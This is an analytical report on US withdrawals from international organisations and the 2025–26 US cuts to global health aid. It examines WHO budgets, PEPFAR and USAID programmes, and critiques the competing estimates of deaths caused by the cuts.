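The United States stayed in the UN throughout the 1990s, but Congress withheld dues until the country owed more than $1 billion. The UN kept going partly by borrowing from its peacekeeping accounts, which delayed payments to governments that had sent troops. In a 1999 law sponsored by Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, Congress offered $926 million in return for reforms and lower dues. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. The other members' combined share rose from 75% to 78%, which permanently raised their bill by 4%. The United States had secured a lasting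 reduction by withholding dues, and no member left over the dispute. UNESCO uses the same scale, so the United States later rejoined it at 22%.

### Which states leave, and whether others follow

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas searched a century of news reports, checked them against archives, and found 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About four-fifths were voluntary withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 average between three and four a year, with no recent increase. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave.

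Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a state is more likely to withdraw if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or if its power is declining. A declining state has a reason to act early because its bargaining position will be weaker later. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict exits, since many populist governments never leave an institution. They regard the second Trump administration as a typical case of a government whose preferences have moved away from those of others, here on human rights, arms control and climate. Researchers disagree about whether states are more likely to leave organisations that have more authority over their members.

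One exit rarely leads to others, but it is more likely to when the departing state is powerful. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1996, the organization lost a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But after Britain left in 2012, eight more states left over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark. It is hard to tell whether they left because Britain had or because they shared its complaint.

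### Whether the organisation dies

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, but not if another body absorbed it. They used survival models, which estimate how much each factor changes the risk of dying in a given year, and controlled for size, region, type of work and the world wars.

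On average, a withdrawal had no statistically detectable effect on an organisation's risk of death, and neither did the number of states leaving. These estimates are imprecise because organisations die rarely, and seldom just after an exit. The margin of error runs from well under half the usual risk to about six times it. When a founding member left, the risk was about five times as high (margin of error 1.4 to 20), though some founders probably left because the organisation was already failing.

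The most surprising result was that organisations tended to survive longer after an economically powerful member left. The size of the estimated effect deserves little weight. It implies that these organisations had almost no chance of dying, which is what such a model produces when none of the relevant cases died in the following year. The definition of "powerful" is also broad. It covers any state in the top fifth by economic output or among an organisation's three largest members, so Australia counts in an association of bauxite producers.

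Of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left, five eventually died. The United States withdrew from 12 between 1919 and 2011, and by the paper's count all 12 survived and it rejoined six. That count seems inconsistent with the paper's account of the International Tin Council, which died in 1990 after the United States and Brazil had declined to sign its renewed treaty in 1982, though falling tin prices were the main cause. Organisations tended to survive longer when the state later reversed its withdrawal. Permanent withdrawals were associated with a higher risk of death, but this result was only borderline significant. The United States is both a founder and the most powerful member of the WHO and UNESCO, the cases that matter most here, so the paper's two main findings give opposite predictions for them.

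Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied international organisations created since 1815 and found that more than a third had died, often with a successor taking over their work. Small and young organisations were the most vulnerable, and major wars killed many. Julia Gray classified international economic organisations by how active they were. She found that only about half were working properly, while well over a third were "zombies" that still existed but achieved little. She attributed the difference mainly to whether a secretariat could attract good staff and act with some independence. A funding cut that drives away an organisation's best staff could therefore turn it into a zombie without appearing in the statistics on death. Figures on exits similarly leave out the American halt to UNESCO's funding in 2011, because it was not a withdrawal.

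Decline of this kind may already be under way in some fields. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025), which introduces fifteen essays on the subject, reports that the legal structures for peacekeeping, human rights and refugee protection remain, but governments are changing what they do within them. Other contributors, notably those writing on trade, expect the rules to last.

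### Why the past may be a poor guide to 2025 and 2026

Earlier US withdrawals mostly came one at a time. When UNESCO lost a quarter of its dues in 1985, the rest of the UN system was still receiving most of its American money. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call Trump's January 2026 list of 66 bodies unprecedented in length, though it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Bodies not on the list have also lost money. Kenny and Collinson's *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (2026) found that many little-known bodies lost American funding in the 2025 budget year, while a commission that controls parasites in the Great Lakes kept its funding.

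A donor willing to rescue an international institution now has to choose among many that are making cuts. Navarro (2026) reports in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* that the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026 and cut its regular budget by about 7%, and that in July its members approved a peacekeeping budget 10% smaller than the last. Farge (2026) reports in *UN refugee agency scales back posts and budget for 2027, documents show* that the agency has cut its 2027 budget by 16% and its headcount by about 3,500, even though it expects more people to be displaced.

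The United States also reversed most of its earlier exits. But it took nearly nineteen years to rejoin UNESCO the first time, and two years after rejoining a second time it gave notice that it would leave again. A government deciding in 2026 whether to replace American money has less reason to expect a future return to be permanent, even if a new president promises one.

In the 1980s Japan's economy was growing fast enough to make it UNESCO's largest contributor, and in the 2010s China replaced it. Even so, other members let UNESCO's budget shrink after 1984, and UNESCO took most of a decade to build up other income after 2011. In 2025 Germany, France and Britain were cutting their own aid budgets while the United States withdrew.

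## How much of the world's health work rests on American money, staff and data?

Development assistance for health is the money that governments, foundations and international bodies give for health in low- and middle-income countries. The United States supplied about 35% of it each year in the decade before 2025, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025). That figure comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025), which summarised an IHME report, put the traditional American share at only about a quarter, perhaps because it refers to a longer period. The United States was the largest source by either estimate.

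Very little American health aid went to the WHO. The United States spent about $15.2 billion on health aid in the year to September 2024, judging by Pew Research Center figures reported in El Cronista's *Trump le suelta la mano al mundo*. In the past decade it never gave the WHO more than $816 million in a year, about a twentieth of that sum. Most of the rest paid for programmes that American agencies ran themselves.

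### What each body received before the cuts

The United States provided 15.6% of the WHO's revenue in 2022–23, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. The United States was the largest single donor, but the EU's members, the European Commission and the European Investment Bank together gave nearly twice as much. American dues held steady at 22% of all members' dues, the highest rate the scale allows. Voluntary payments, which funded particular work such as polio eradication and emergency response, varied widely, from $105 million in the 2020 budget year to $694 million in 2022.

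The Global Fund relied on the United States for about a third of its money. American law caps the country's contribution at 33% of what all donors give, so other donors must give about two dollars for every American dollar. Congress wanted the cap to push other donors to pay, but it also lowers the maximum American contribution when they give less.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, got roughly an eighth of its budget from the United States. UNAIDS, the UN programme that coordinates work on HIV and compiles global statistics on it, got about two-fifths. The polio programme received American money and relied on the laboratories and epidemiologists of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency that helped found the programme.

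Global health work depended most heavily on PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, an American programme rather than an international body. George W. Bush launched it in 2003. A State Department office coordinated it, and USAID and the CDC paid for most of the clinics, medicines and health workers. HIV has accounted for between 42% and 50% of the American global health budget since 2017, according to KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area*.

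Donor governments spent $8.3 billion on HIV in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. The United States provided $6.7 billion of it, or 81%, up from 59% in 2011. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025* shows that the other governments' combined spending halved over the same period, from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion. Much of the increase in dependence therefore came from other donors cutting back while the United States kept paying.

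USAID was the main agency for the rest of the American health programme, including malaria, tuberculosis, maternal health and family planning. The United States provided 43% of donor governments' funding for family planning in 2024 and 3% in 2025, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025*.

The countries most exposed to aid cuts are those that pay for little of their own health care. Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation* lists Malawi and South Sudan, where outside donors cover up to 60% of health spending, along with Lesotho, Mozambique and Uganda. The 60% figure includes all donors, not only the United States.

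The percentage of American health money a country lost does not measure how much it depended on that money. Bangladesh lost 97% in 2025, according to Think Global Health, but it had been getting less than $80 million a year for about 170 million people. South Africa lost 78%, but it pays for most of its HIV programme itself. Sub-Saharan Africa lost the most in dollars.

### Staff, medicines and data

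Besides the staff it has since recalled, the United States provided the WHO with reference laboratories and with scientists for its outbreak teams. The laboratories still exist, and if they keep their staff, a later US government could reconnect them to the WHO faster than another country could build new ones.

USAID also bought medicines. Its largest health contract paid a company to forecast how many HIV drugs, malaria tests and contraceptives each country would need, order them in bulk, ship them and track the stock. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, deliveries stopped, and a waiver for life-saving treatment restarted only some of them. A health ministry that replaces the money still has to do the forecasting and ordering, and manufacturers can take months to fill an order.

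The Demographic and Health Surveys, which USAID had funded since 1984, sent interviewers to ask households about births, child deaths, vaccination and contraception. The programme has carried out more than 400 surveys in about 90 countries. Where a government registers few births and deaths, these surveys are often the main evidence for how many children die. USAID ended the programme's contract in February 2025, and the Gates Foundation later paid to finish surveys already under way.

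In 2026 the State Department invited bids for new work on population surveys, due by 15 September. The totals in KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism* imply that at most about $80 million is available. The department had announced no awards by November. Even if the surveys were replaced quickly, there would be a gap in the data for the years when researchers most need to measure the effects of the cuts.

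USAID set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia, to combine rainfall, harvest and food-price data into projections of hunger up to eight months ahead. The network went offline at the end of January 2025 and resumed reporting in the middle of that year. Relief agencies could not simply switch to the main UN-backed system for classifying hunger in the meantime, because that system draws on FEWS NET's analysis.

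PEPFAR's data have not come back in the same way. The programme used to publish detailed results regularly, and in KJZZ's *Trump's global health strategy is emerging. What will the Democratic Congress say?* (2026), former USAID official Ramona Godbole called it a "gold standard" for doing so. Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* reports that, as of 1 December 2026, the United States had again not released the figures.

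### The WHO's finances since the exit notice

The Trump administration sent the WHO its formal letter of withdrawal on 22 January 2025. Within three weeks, WHO officials had circulated a draft of members' dues, called the "78% model", that left out the American 22% without spreading it among the other members. On their figures, dues for 2025 came to about $574 million, including about $126 million from the United States. The 20% increase that members approved in May 2025 brings in about $90 million more a year from the other members. That does not fully cover the lost American dues, and it replaces none of the larger American voluntary payments.

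In May 2025 members also approved a much smaller budget for 2026–27 than the one the WHO's Executive Board had considered. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Leclerc's European Parliament briefing, *World Health Organization at a crossroads*.

| Part of the budget | 2024–25 | Proposed for 2026–27 | Adopted for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base programmes | 4,968 | 5,324 | 4,267 |
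| Polio eradication | 694 | 976 | 771 |
| Special programmes | 172 | 173 | 169 |
| Emergency operations and appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 6,834 | 7,473 | 6,207 |

The base budget, which pays for the WHO's technical staff, standards and country offices, was cut from a proposed $5.3 billion to just under $4.3 billion. That is a fifth less than proposed and 14% less than members approved for 2024–25. Polio got more than before and emergencies kept the same sum, so the base programmes took almost the whole reduction. In May 2026 the WHO was still nearly $1 billion short of funding the approved two-year budget, according to Think Global Health.

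As its budget shrank, the WHO cut staff and reduced the number of departments at its Geneva headquarters from 67 to 36. KFF reports that the WHO eliminated almost 3,000 posts, or 22% of its staff, between January and June 2025, and Leclerc puts the reduction at 25%. But the director-general's report to members gave a drop of nearly 10% in 2025, to 8,569 people. The starting workforce would be about 13,500 by KFF's figures and about 9,500 by the director-general's, so the two must count different groups of workers.

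Unpaid dues to the WHO had reached $184 million by the end of 2025. The United States owed three-quarters of the unpaid dues for that year, and 46 other members had also failed to pay on time. The WHO argues that the United States cannot leave before it pays. It cites a condition Congress set when it approved membership in 1948, which requires the country to meet its financial obligations for the WHO's current fiscal year before withdrawing.

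In May 2026 the WHO told members which work it had given up. It no longer leads certain international trials of tuberculosis treatments and newborn care, and it has handed over logistics work that helped poorer countries manufacture health products. It left some work on protecting people in humanitarian crises to UNICEF and the UN Population Fund, and moved some disease surveillance to Germany. The WHO described these as decisions about where it adds most value. Some may have been sensible anyway, but the WHO was running out of money, so it is hard to tell which it would have made with a full budget.

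The WHO also can't easily move money to the gaps the United States left. Most of its $3.1 billion revenue in 2025 was voluntary. Only 8% of the voluntary money supporting its budget was flexible or tied just to a broad theme, and donors had earmarked the rest. Contributions to the fund it draws on in the first days of an emergency fell by more than 30% in a year. During the Ebola outbreak in May 2026, Britain told the WHO's board it was worried that the emergency programme had too little money.

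There is no sign of American money returning soon. The State Department spending bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 bars any payment to the WHO, as its sponsor, Diaz-Balart, explained in *Diaz-Balart Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 8595*.

### What American health aid now consists of

Congress appropriates American aid money, an agency commits it by signing contracts or grants, and the agency disburses it when it pays the bills. Since 2025 the amounts appropriated, committed and disbursed have diverged, so a figure for one can be very misleading about the others.

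Congress has continued to fund global health work, giving the State Department $9.4 billion for it in the 2026 budget year. The bipartisan draft of that law set aside $5.8 billion for HIV and $300 million for Gavi. For 2027, a Senate committee proposed $9.7 billion and the House $8.8 billion, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). The 2027 budget year began on 1 October 2026, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final figure by mid-November.

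Mario Díaz-Balart, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, argued that the United States can spend less on PEPFAR and get the same results because partner countries are contributing more of their own money. He also said the programme "cannot, and should not, go on forever".

In 2025 the Trump administration ended 80% of American global health awards, according to Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026). American payments for HIV fell from $6.7 billion in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, although Congress had kept HIV appropriations steady. The administration also cancelled more than $550 million that Congress had approved for family planning. Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026) reported that Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the cuts, had found billions of dollars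 for global health unspent. KFF's HIV figures support the broader finding that money went unspent. Some of it can still be spent later, but clinics that have closed may not reopen.

Early estimates of the cut in American health aid were too high. In July 2025 IHME estimated that this aid had fallen by 67%, or more than $9 billion, and that the world total had fallen by 21%. Its newer estimates, in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), show the world total falling by 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026. American aid fell by $668 million, or 8%, in 2026, which implies about $8.4 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in 2026. The first estimate implied less than $5 billion for 2025. If IHME has not changed its 2024 figure much, the American cut in 2025 was closer to two-fifths than two-thirds. The United States is still the largest source of health aid, though Britain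 cut more in 2026.

Much of what remains goes through agreements with individual governments, which the administration introduced in its America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025. By November 2026, 36 countries had signed. The United States had committed $15.9 billion and the partner governments $10.3 billion, in most cases over five years. The American commitment comes to about $3.2 billion a year, a third of what Congress appropriated for 2026. The State Department also plans to award up to $4.5 billion in grants, some within these agreements and some outside them.

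American payments shrink over the life of an agreement, while the partner country's spending has to rise. KFF calculates that the agreements amount to a 34% drop in American health aid. Public Citizen estimates that American health funding to 18 of the countries will be 59% lower in 2030 than in the years before 2025 (Cullinan 2026, *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%*). The second figure is larger partly because it describes the end of the period, when the payments are smallest.

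KFF's *Assessing Co-Financing Requirements in the America First Global Health Strategy MOU Countries* examines how much 34 of these countries would have to spend in 2026–28 to meet the US requirements and a similar but much smaller one from the Global Fund. Together they would have to raise their own health spending by 6% over its 2021–23 level. The required increase is 54% in Tanzania and above 20% in five other African countries, but the median is 0.1% for countries with an income per person above $4,000 a year. KFF found no clear link between how much the United States asks of a country and how much the country can afford.

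Recipient governments have had little room to bargain. Activists in Zambia showed that a draft agreement would have tied health money to American access to the country's copper and other minerals. After a public outcry, the two governments removed the minerals terms, and in October 2026 they signed a health agreement that includes $1.5 billion from the United States over five years and $975 million from Zambia. Zimbabwe could not agree terms and lost its American health aid. Many of the agreements also require countries to share samples or data on dangerous pathogens. The United States has not published the texts, although the State Department says it shares every signed agreement with Congress.

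Long before Trump, handing programmes over to the countries that use them had support from both American parties. Critics mostly object to the speed. Kenny (2026), in *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements*, supports the handover but thinks the poorest countries cannot take over so quickly, and that many of them signed, "under financial duress", promises they can't credibly keep. Where a government falls short, he wants the administration to keep life-saving services going with money Congress has already appropriated.

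## What has happened to people's health since the American cuts of 2025?

The best available estimate is that AIDS killed fewer people in 2025 than in any year for more than three decades. That same year, researchers forecast that dismantling USAID would cause well over a million extra deaths by the end of the year. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since the forecasts cover every cause of death and compare the cuts with a world in which the aid had continued. But the Center for Global Development, a think tank that made its own forecasts, now thinks the toll for the 2025 budget year was probably much lower than it had predicted. There is far less evidence of any kind for diseases other than HIV.

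### How the Lancet study reached 91 million and 14 million

Cavalcanti and colleagues published the most quoted forecast in the medical journal The Lancet in mid-2025. They estimated how many deaths USAID prevented between 2001 and 2021, then used the result to forecast what would happen if its funding stopped.

They began with yearly figures for 133 low- and middle-income countries on death rates, USAID money received per person, and factors that affect health, such as income, schooling, sanitation and hospital beds. They used age-standardised death rates, which show what each country's rate would be if all countries had the same mix of ages. Without that adjustment, a country with many young people would look healthier than it is. They then sorted the observations into four groups by funding. The baseline group got less than $2 per person a year, and the highest group got at least $7.10,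 with an average of about $20.

Next they fitted a regression, which estimates how the death rate varies with funding when the other characteristics stay the same. In outline:

ln(death rate) = country + funding group + other characteristics + crisis years

The "country" term is a separate constant for each country that accounts for factors that hardly change, such as climate, so the model in effect compares Malawi in a well-funded year with Malawi in a poorly funded one. Death rates were 6% lower than at baseline with low funding, 9% lower with intermediate funding and 15% lower with high funding. High funding was associated with a 32% lower death rate among children under five and a 65% lower death rate from HIV.

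To turn these percentages into deaths, they set USAID funding to zero in the fitted model, kept everything else the same and counted the extra deaths. The total was 91.8 million over 21 years, with a margin of error from 85.7 to 98.3 million, and about 30 million of the deaths were of children under five.

For the forecast, they projected each country's characteristics to 2030 and compared keeping USAID funding at its 2023 level with cutting it by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026 on. They ran the comparison 1,000 times, varying the estimates at random within their margins of error. They forecast that the cuts would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 1.8 million in 2025 (range 1.0 to 2.5 million).

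That range covers only the statistical uncertainty in the regression. It leaves out the possibility that the regression measures something other than USAID's effect, or that funding does not go to zero. Cavalcanti and colleagues called their scenario a worst case, and it hasn't happened. According to the Center for Global Development, USAID's payments fell by 23% in the 2025 budget year, and the State Department took over part of the work. The main version of the model is poorly suited to a cut of that size. A country whose funding falls from $20 a person to $15 stays in the highest funding group, so the model predicts no extra deaths there.

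People often quote the number without the scenario it assumes. In July 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said that Elon Musk had "possibly sentenced to death" 4.5 million children by dismantling USAID. That figure is the study's worst-case total for child deaths up to 2030. Musk called him a liar and threatened to sue, according to Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026).

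### Does the regression isolate USAID's effect?

A year earlier, Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?* had made the bluntest objection to the study, which was that it credited one agency with more than the whole world's progress. If the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died by 2021, and most of that progress took place in China, which received little USAID funding. This comparison is unfair because it uses crude death rates, which rise as populations age, so it understates the real progress. It also measures progress since 2001, whereas Cavalcanti and colleagues compared actual funding with none, and USAID was already preventing deaths in 2001.

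A comparison with total deaths raises a harder problem for the estimate of 92 million prevented deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues say this equals 7% of all deaths in their 133 countries, which implies about 1.3 billion deaths in 21 years. Subtracting the prevented deaths leaves about 58 million a year, but the UN figures show only about 55 million a year for the whole world. The most likely explanation is that they multiplied age-standardised death rates by actual populations, which in poor countries are younger than the standard one. If so, the 92 million is too high, though the correct figure would still be in the tens of millions.

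Donors also tend to help the same countries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each donor's money. Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University who praised the study's methods, raised this problem with the American broadcaster NPR (Lambert 2025). A later study in The Lancet Global Health, led from the Federal University of Bahia in Brazil, examined aid from all donors to 93 countries between 2002 and 2021 (CIDRAP, *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*). The table compares that study's results with those for USAID alone, which helps show how serious the problem is.

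| Cause of death | Reduction with high USAID funding | Reduction with high aid from all donors |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 15% | 23% |
| All causes, children under five | 32% | 39% |
| HIV/AIDS | 65% | 70% |
| Malaria | 51% | 56% |
| Neglected tropical diseases | 50% | 54% |

USAID managed about 60% of American aid, and American aid is about a third of what governments give, by Reason's figures, so USAID supplied roughly a fifth of the total. Yet its estimated effects are nearly as large as those of all aid together. The studies cover different countries and amounts of money, so subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake. But it's hard to see how the other four-fifths of aid could add so little unless the USAID estimates already include much of what other donors achieved.

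The regression may also attribute to USAID progress that would have happened anyway. USAID funding per person roughly doubled over the period, while better medicines and rising incomes were also lowering death rates. Researchers usually correct for this by including a separate constant for each year, which removes changes shared by all countries. Cavalcanti and colleagues list these constants only for crisis years in their methods section, but describe them as covering every year in their discussion.

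*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, rebuilds the study's analysis for 129 countries without the control variables. When countries were sorted into funding groups over the whole period, high funding was associated with a death rate about 14% lower, close to the original result. When they were sorted again each year, to allow for the general rise in funding, the effect fell to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant. A different statistical model also gave a small effect that was not statistically significant.

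The post's author suspected that the researchers had picked the methods that gave strong results. A commenter replied that results from such a simplified model were bound to be unstable, because dropping the controls adds noise. The post also used crude death rates, so its test was not quite the same. Cavalcanti and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the model and the groupings. But they did not publish their code or the combined dataset, which would have let the post's author check.

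The study's choice of controls could make its estimate too low or too high. Reason magazine objected that USAID itself pays for some of the things the study controls for, such as piped water and schooling. Holding water supply constant leaves out any lives USAID saved by providing water, which makes the agency look less effective. But it can also distort the estimate in either direction if something else, such as a competent government, improves both the water supply and people's health.

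In the study's favour, deaths from injuries did not vary with USAID funding. Aid should have little effect on these deaths, so a link would have suggested faulty data or a general difference between well-funded and poorly funded years. But this test can't separate USAID's effect from that of other health donors or better medicines, which should also leave injury deaths largely unchanged.

Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development told CNN that people should treat the precise numbers in such studies with caution, but he thought the studies were probably right that many people would die. The evidence on HIV treatment alone makes it very likely that American aid has prevented millions of deaths, but 91 million is probably too high an estimate of the deaths USAID prevented by itself.

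### Do cuts undo the gains?

A forecast has to assume how fast death rates rise when the money goes, even if its account of the past is correct. Cavalcanti and colleagues applied the past relationship in reverse, so annual extra deaths peak at 2.5 million in 2026, the second year. That seems too fast for some causes of death, because clinics, trained nurses and water pipes outlast the grants that paid for them, and people with untreated HIV typically survive for years. It may be too slow for others, because a government that has relied on a donor's supply chain for twenty years may cope worse after suddenly losing it than a government that never had one.

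The forecast also leaves out any response by governments: each country's health spending continues on its earlier trend, with no increase to replace the American grants. The result therefore estimates the effect American money was having, and it is an upper limit on the harm if others replace some of that money.

If current cuts by all donors continue, the 2026 study forecasts 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030, including 2.5 million among children under five. *Financing the transition*, a paper on how poorer countries could sustain disease control, gives an uncertainty range of 6.2 to 12.6 million and describes this as the mild scenario. In the severe scenario, the forecast is 22.6 million deaths, including 5.4 million among young children. The study estimates that American aid fell by 56% between 2023 and 2026, and that Britain and Germany made cuts of more than a third. Although the 9.4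 million forecast covers cuts by every donor, it is lower than the 2025 study's estimate for ending USAID alone.

### Counting lives by the dollar

The Center for Global Development calculated most of its figures by adding up estimates for individual programmes, rather than using country-level regressions. For HIV, it started with the 20.6 million people whose treatment the United States was paying for. People with untreated HIV survive for a median of about 12.5 years, so the think tank assumed that about 8% of these patients would die each year without the drugs. That gives about 1.6 million lives saved a year.

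In March 2025 the Center for Global Development added similar estimates for tuberculosis, malaria, vaccines and humanitarian relief, and calculated that all American aid saved 3.3 million lives a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million. These are gross figures, which assume that nobody else would have stepped in. The think tank also looked for net figures, which compare countries that received the aid with similar ones that did not. For vaccines, the gross figure was 502,000 lives a year and the net figure was 19,000. For HIV and malaria, the net figures were higher than the gross ones, perhaps because the programmes strengthened health systems in general, or because the underlying studies overstated the effects. For humanitarian aid, one method gave 549,000 lives and another gave 9,000.

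In December, the Center for Global Development (2025) applied the gross figures to the cuts. It divided the fall in American payments by the average cost of saving a life:

- Health: $3.1 billion less than in 2024 ÷ $3,457 a life ≈ 900,000 deaths
- Humanitarian and food aid: $1.9 billion less than in 2024 ÷ $17,837 a life ≈ 109,000 deaths

This method gives about a million deaths in the 2025 budget year, or about 510,000 if the comparison year is 2023, when health payments were much lower. Dividing by an average cost also assumes that the administration cut the most useful work as deeply as the least useful. The think tank acknowledged that the administration had protected life-saving programmes to some extent, and it called any estimate "guesswork" until someone published data on what the programmes were delivering.

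Such data appeared for HIV treatment in 2026 and are the main reason the think tank changed its mind. In the first three months of 2025, as many as 3.7 million people may have stopped getting antiretroviral drugs, which keep HIV in check, from PEPFAR-supported clinics. By the end of September, the number receiving them had roughly returned to its level of a year earlier.

### HIV treatment held, and prevention did not

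UNAIDS (2026) estimated that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, down from 600,000 in 2024. New HIV infections fell from 1.3 million to 1.2 million. In December 2025, 32.1 million people were on treatment, 3% more than a year earlier. That number had usually grown by about 4% a year, so progress continued, but more slowly.

Treatment recovered partly because PEPFAR put its smaller budget into drugs and their delivery. Drugs are a small part of the cost of HIV programmes (16% in Uganda in 2022). PEPFAR kept supplying them while cutting staff by 22% and doing 14 million fewer HIV tests. Some clinics also used up stocks and money they had received before the freeze, so they cannot rely on these again.

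Governments in the affected countries also raised their own HIV spending by 4% in 2025, or about $0.4 billion, while money from abroad fell by $1.6 billion, or 18%. They therefore replaced about a quarter of the loss, and total HIV spending fell by 6%. UNAIDS found that they gave priority to treatment, because patients who stop taking the drugs become ill. More than 55 countries have since promised further increases. Many will struggle to sustain these increases, because 28 African countries already spend more on debt than on health.

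HIV prevention lost the most. The number of people receiving pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that stops people catching HIV, fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia. It fell by 38% in the 62 countries that reported figures to UNAIDS, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *‘Perilous moment’ threatens to reverse years of gains in HIV/AIDS response*. One donor government's programme carried out 22% fewer HIV tests in countries with a lot of HIV and spent 93% less on condoms. Groups run by the people most at risk relied almost entirely on foreign money and also cut their services. In a survey of 79 such groups in 47 countries, services for sex workers had shrunk by 82%.

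South Africa, which has more people on PrEP than any other country, lost much of its foreign funding for PrEP, but the number of people it reached fell by only 8%. Ethiopia and Uganda expanded PrEP with domestic and other funding.

### Why the harm may not show yet

Cuts to HIV prevention and testing affect deaths slowly. Someone who catches HIV in 2025 because a clinic has no PrEP may feel well for years and, without treatment, might die in the late 2030s. Someone who misses a test starts treatment later, often when the disease is advanced. Over the past decade, 25% to 40% of people with HIV already had severely weakened immune systems when they were diagnosed or began treatment. Less testing should raise that share, and deaths should rise some time later. Clinics that test less also find fewer infections, so a country's count of new cases can fall while the virus spreads faster.

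Most of the countries with the most AIDS deaths do not count them directly. UNAIDS estimates the deaths with a model that draws on surveys and treatment records, and its 2025 estimate ranges from 430,000 to 780,000. If 3.7 million people had gone without drugs for three months, the 8% annual death rate that the Center for Global Development assumed would imply about 74,000 extra deaths. The true number is probably lower, because immune damage takes time to build up and some of the patients recorded as missing were still in treatment. But with so wide a range, an increase of 74,000 would be very hard to detect in the UNAIDS figures, particularly if the model relies on treatment numbers from the end of the year, when most patients were back.

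The decline in deaths from 2024 to 2025 therefore doesn't show that the cuts were harmless. It does make a catastrophe in the first year unlikely, at least for HIV, which accounted for half of the lives saved by American aid. UNAIDS expects the full effects to become clear over the next few years.

UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026), the press release for the report, warned that without urgent action more than 3 million people could become infected by 2030. At the current rate of 1.2 million infections a year, the world would pass that number in under three years even without a resurgence. The figure comes from the full report, which compares a future in which countries meet ambitious new targets with one in which services stay at their 2025 level. The difference is 3.2 million infections and 1.3 million deaths. These figures estimate the benefit of meeting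 the targets, so they are little evidence of what the American cuts have done.

### Malaria, tuberculosis, children and hunger

Evidence on other diseases is less complete and arrives later. In July 2026, the latest UNAIDS figure for tuberculosis deaths among people with HIV was for 2024, when there were about 150,000. The American malaria programme's website was still offline in December 2025.

The clearest warning sign on malaria comes from northern Cameroon, where the Center for Global Development relayed reports of a sharp rise in deaths after medicine supplies broke down. In March 2025, Symons and colleagues had estimated that a year's disruption to the American malaria programme's supply chain would cause almost 15 million extra cases and 107,000 deaths worldwide. The actual cuts were smaller. USAID's malaria payments fell by 18% in the 2025 budget year, but its commitments of new money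 rose by 44%, partly because Congress pressed for health programmes to continue. Payments for tuberculosis fell by 29%, but new commitments also rose. The increase in commitments should limit the damage from 2026 on, but it can't help people who needed malaria treatment in mid-2025.

The best measure of children's health that covers 2025 is again for HIV. Mothers passed the virus to about 93,000 babies that year, the first time the number had been below 100,000 since the early 1980s. Several badly affected countries had trouble providing HIV services to pregnant women early in the year, but the full-year figures suggest that they restored them. Like the Lancet forecasts, *Aid cut, lives lost* is a projection. It estimates from the fall in health spending how many more women might die in pregnancy and childbirth in six West and Central African countries, including Nigeria and Chad.

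The Center for Global Development still fears that many people died of hunger. In the 2025 budget year, USAID's payments fell by 57% in Yemen, 49% in Somalia and just over 40% in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Yemen, American cuts ended food aid for 2.4 million people and nutritional care for 100,000 children. Reports from northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps near Myanmar described more deaths from malnutrition, caused partly by a shortage of the special foods used to treat starving children. War, drought and cuts by other donors also affected many of these places, so nobody can say what share of the deaths the American cuts caused.

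Few of the places affected register deaths reliably, and the cuts removed some of the people who kept records. "We're flying blind," the aid expert Jeremy Konyndyk told CNN. Household surveys like those USAID used to fund also cover past years, so one carried out in 2027 or 2028 could still measure child deaths in 2025 if someone pays for it and the families can be found.

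## How far does protection against pandemics and biological weapons depend on the United States?

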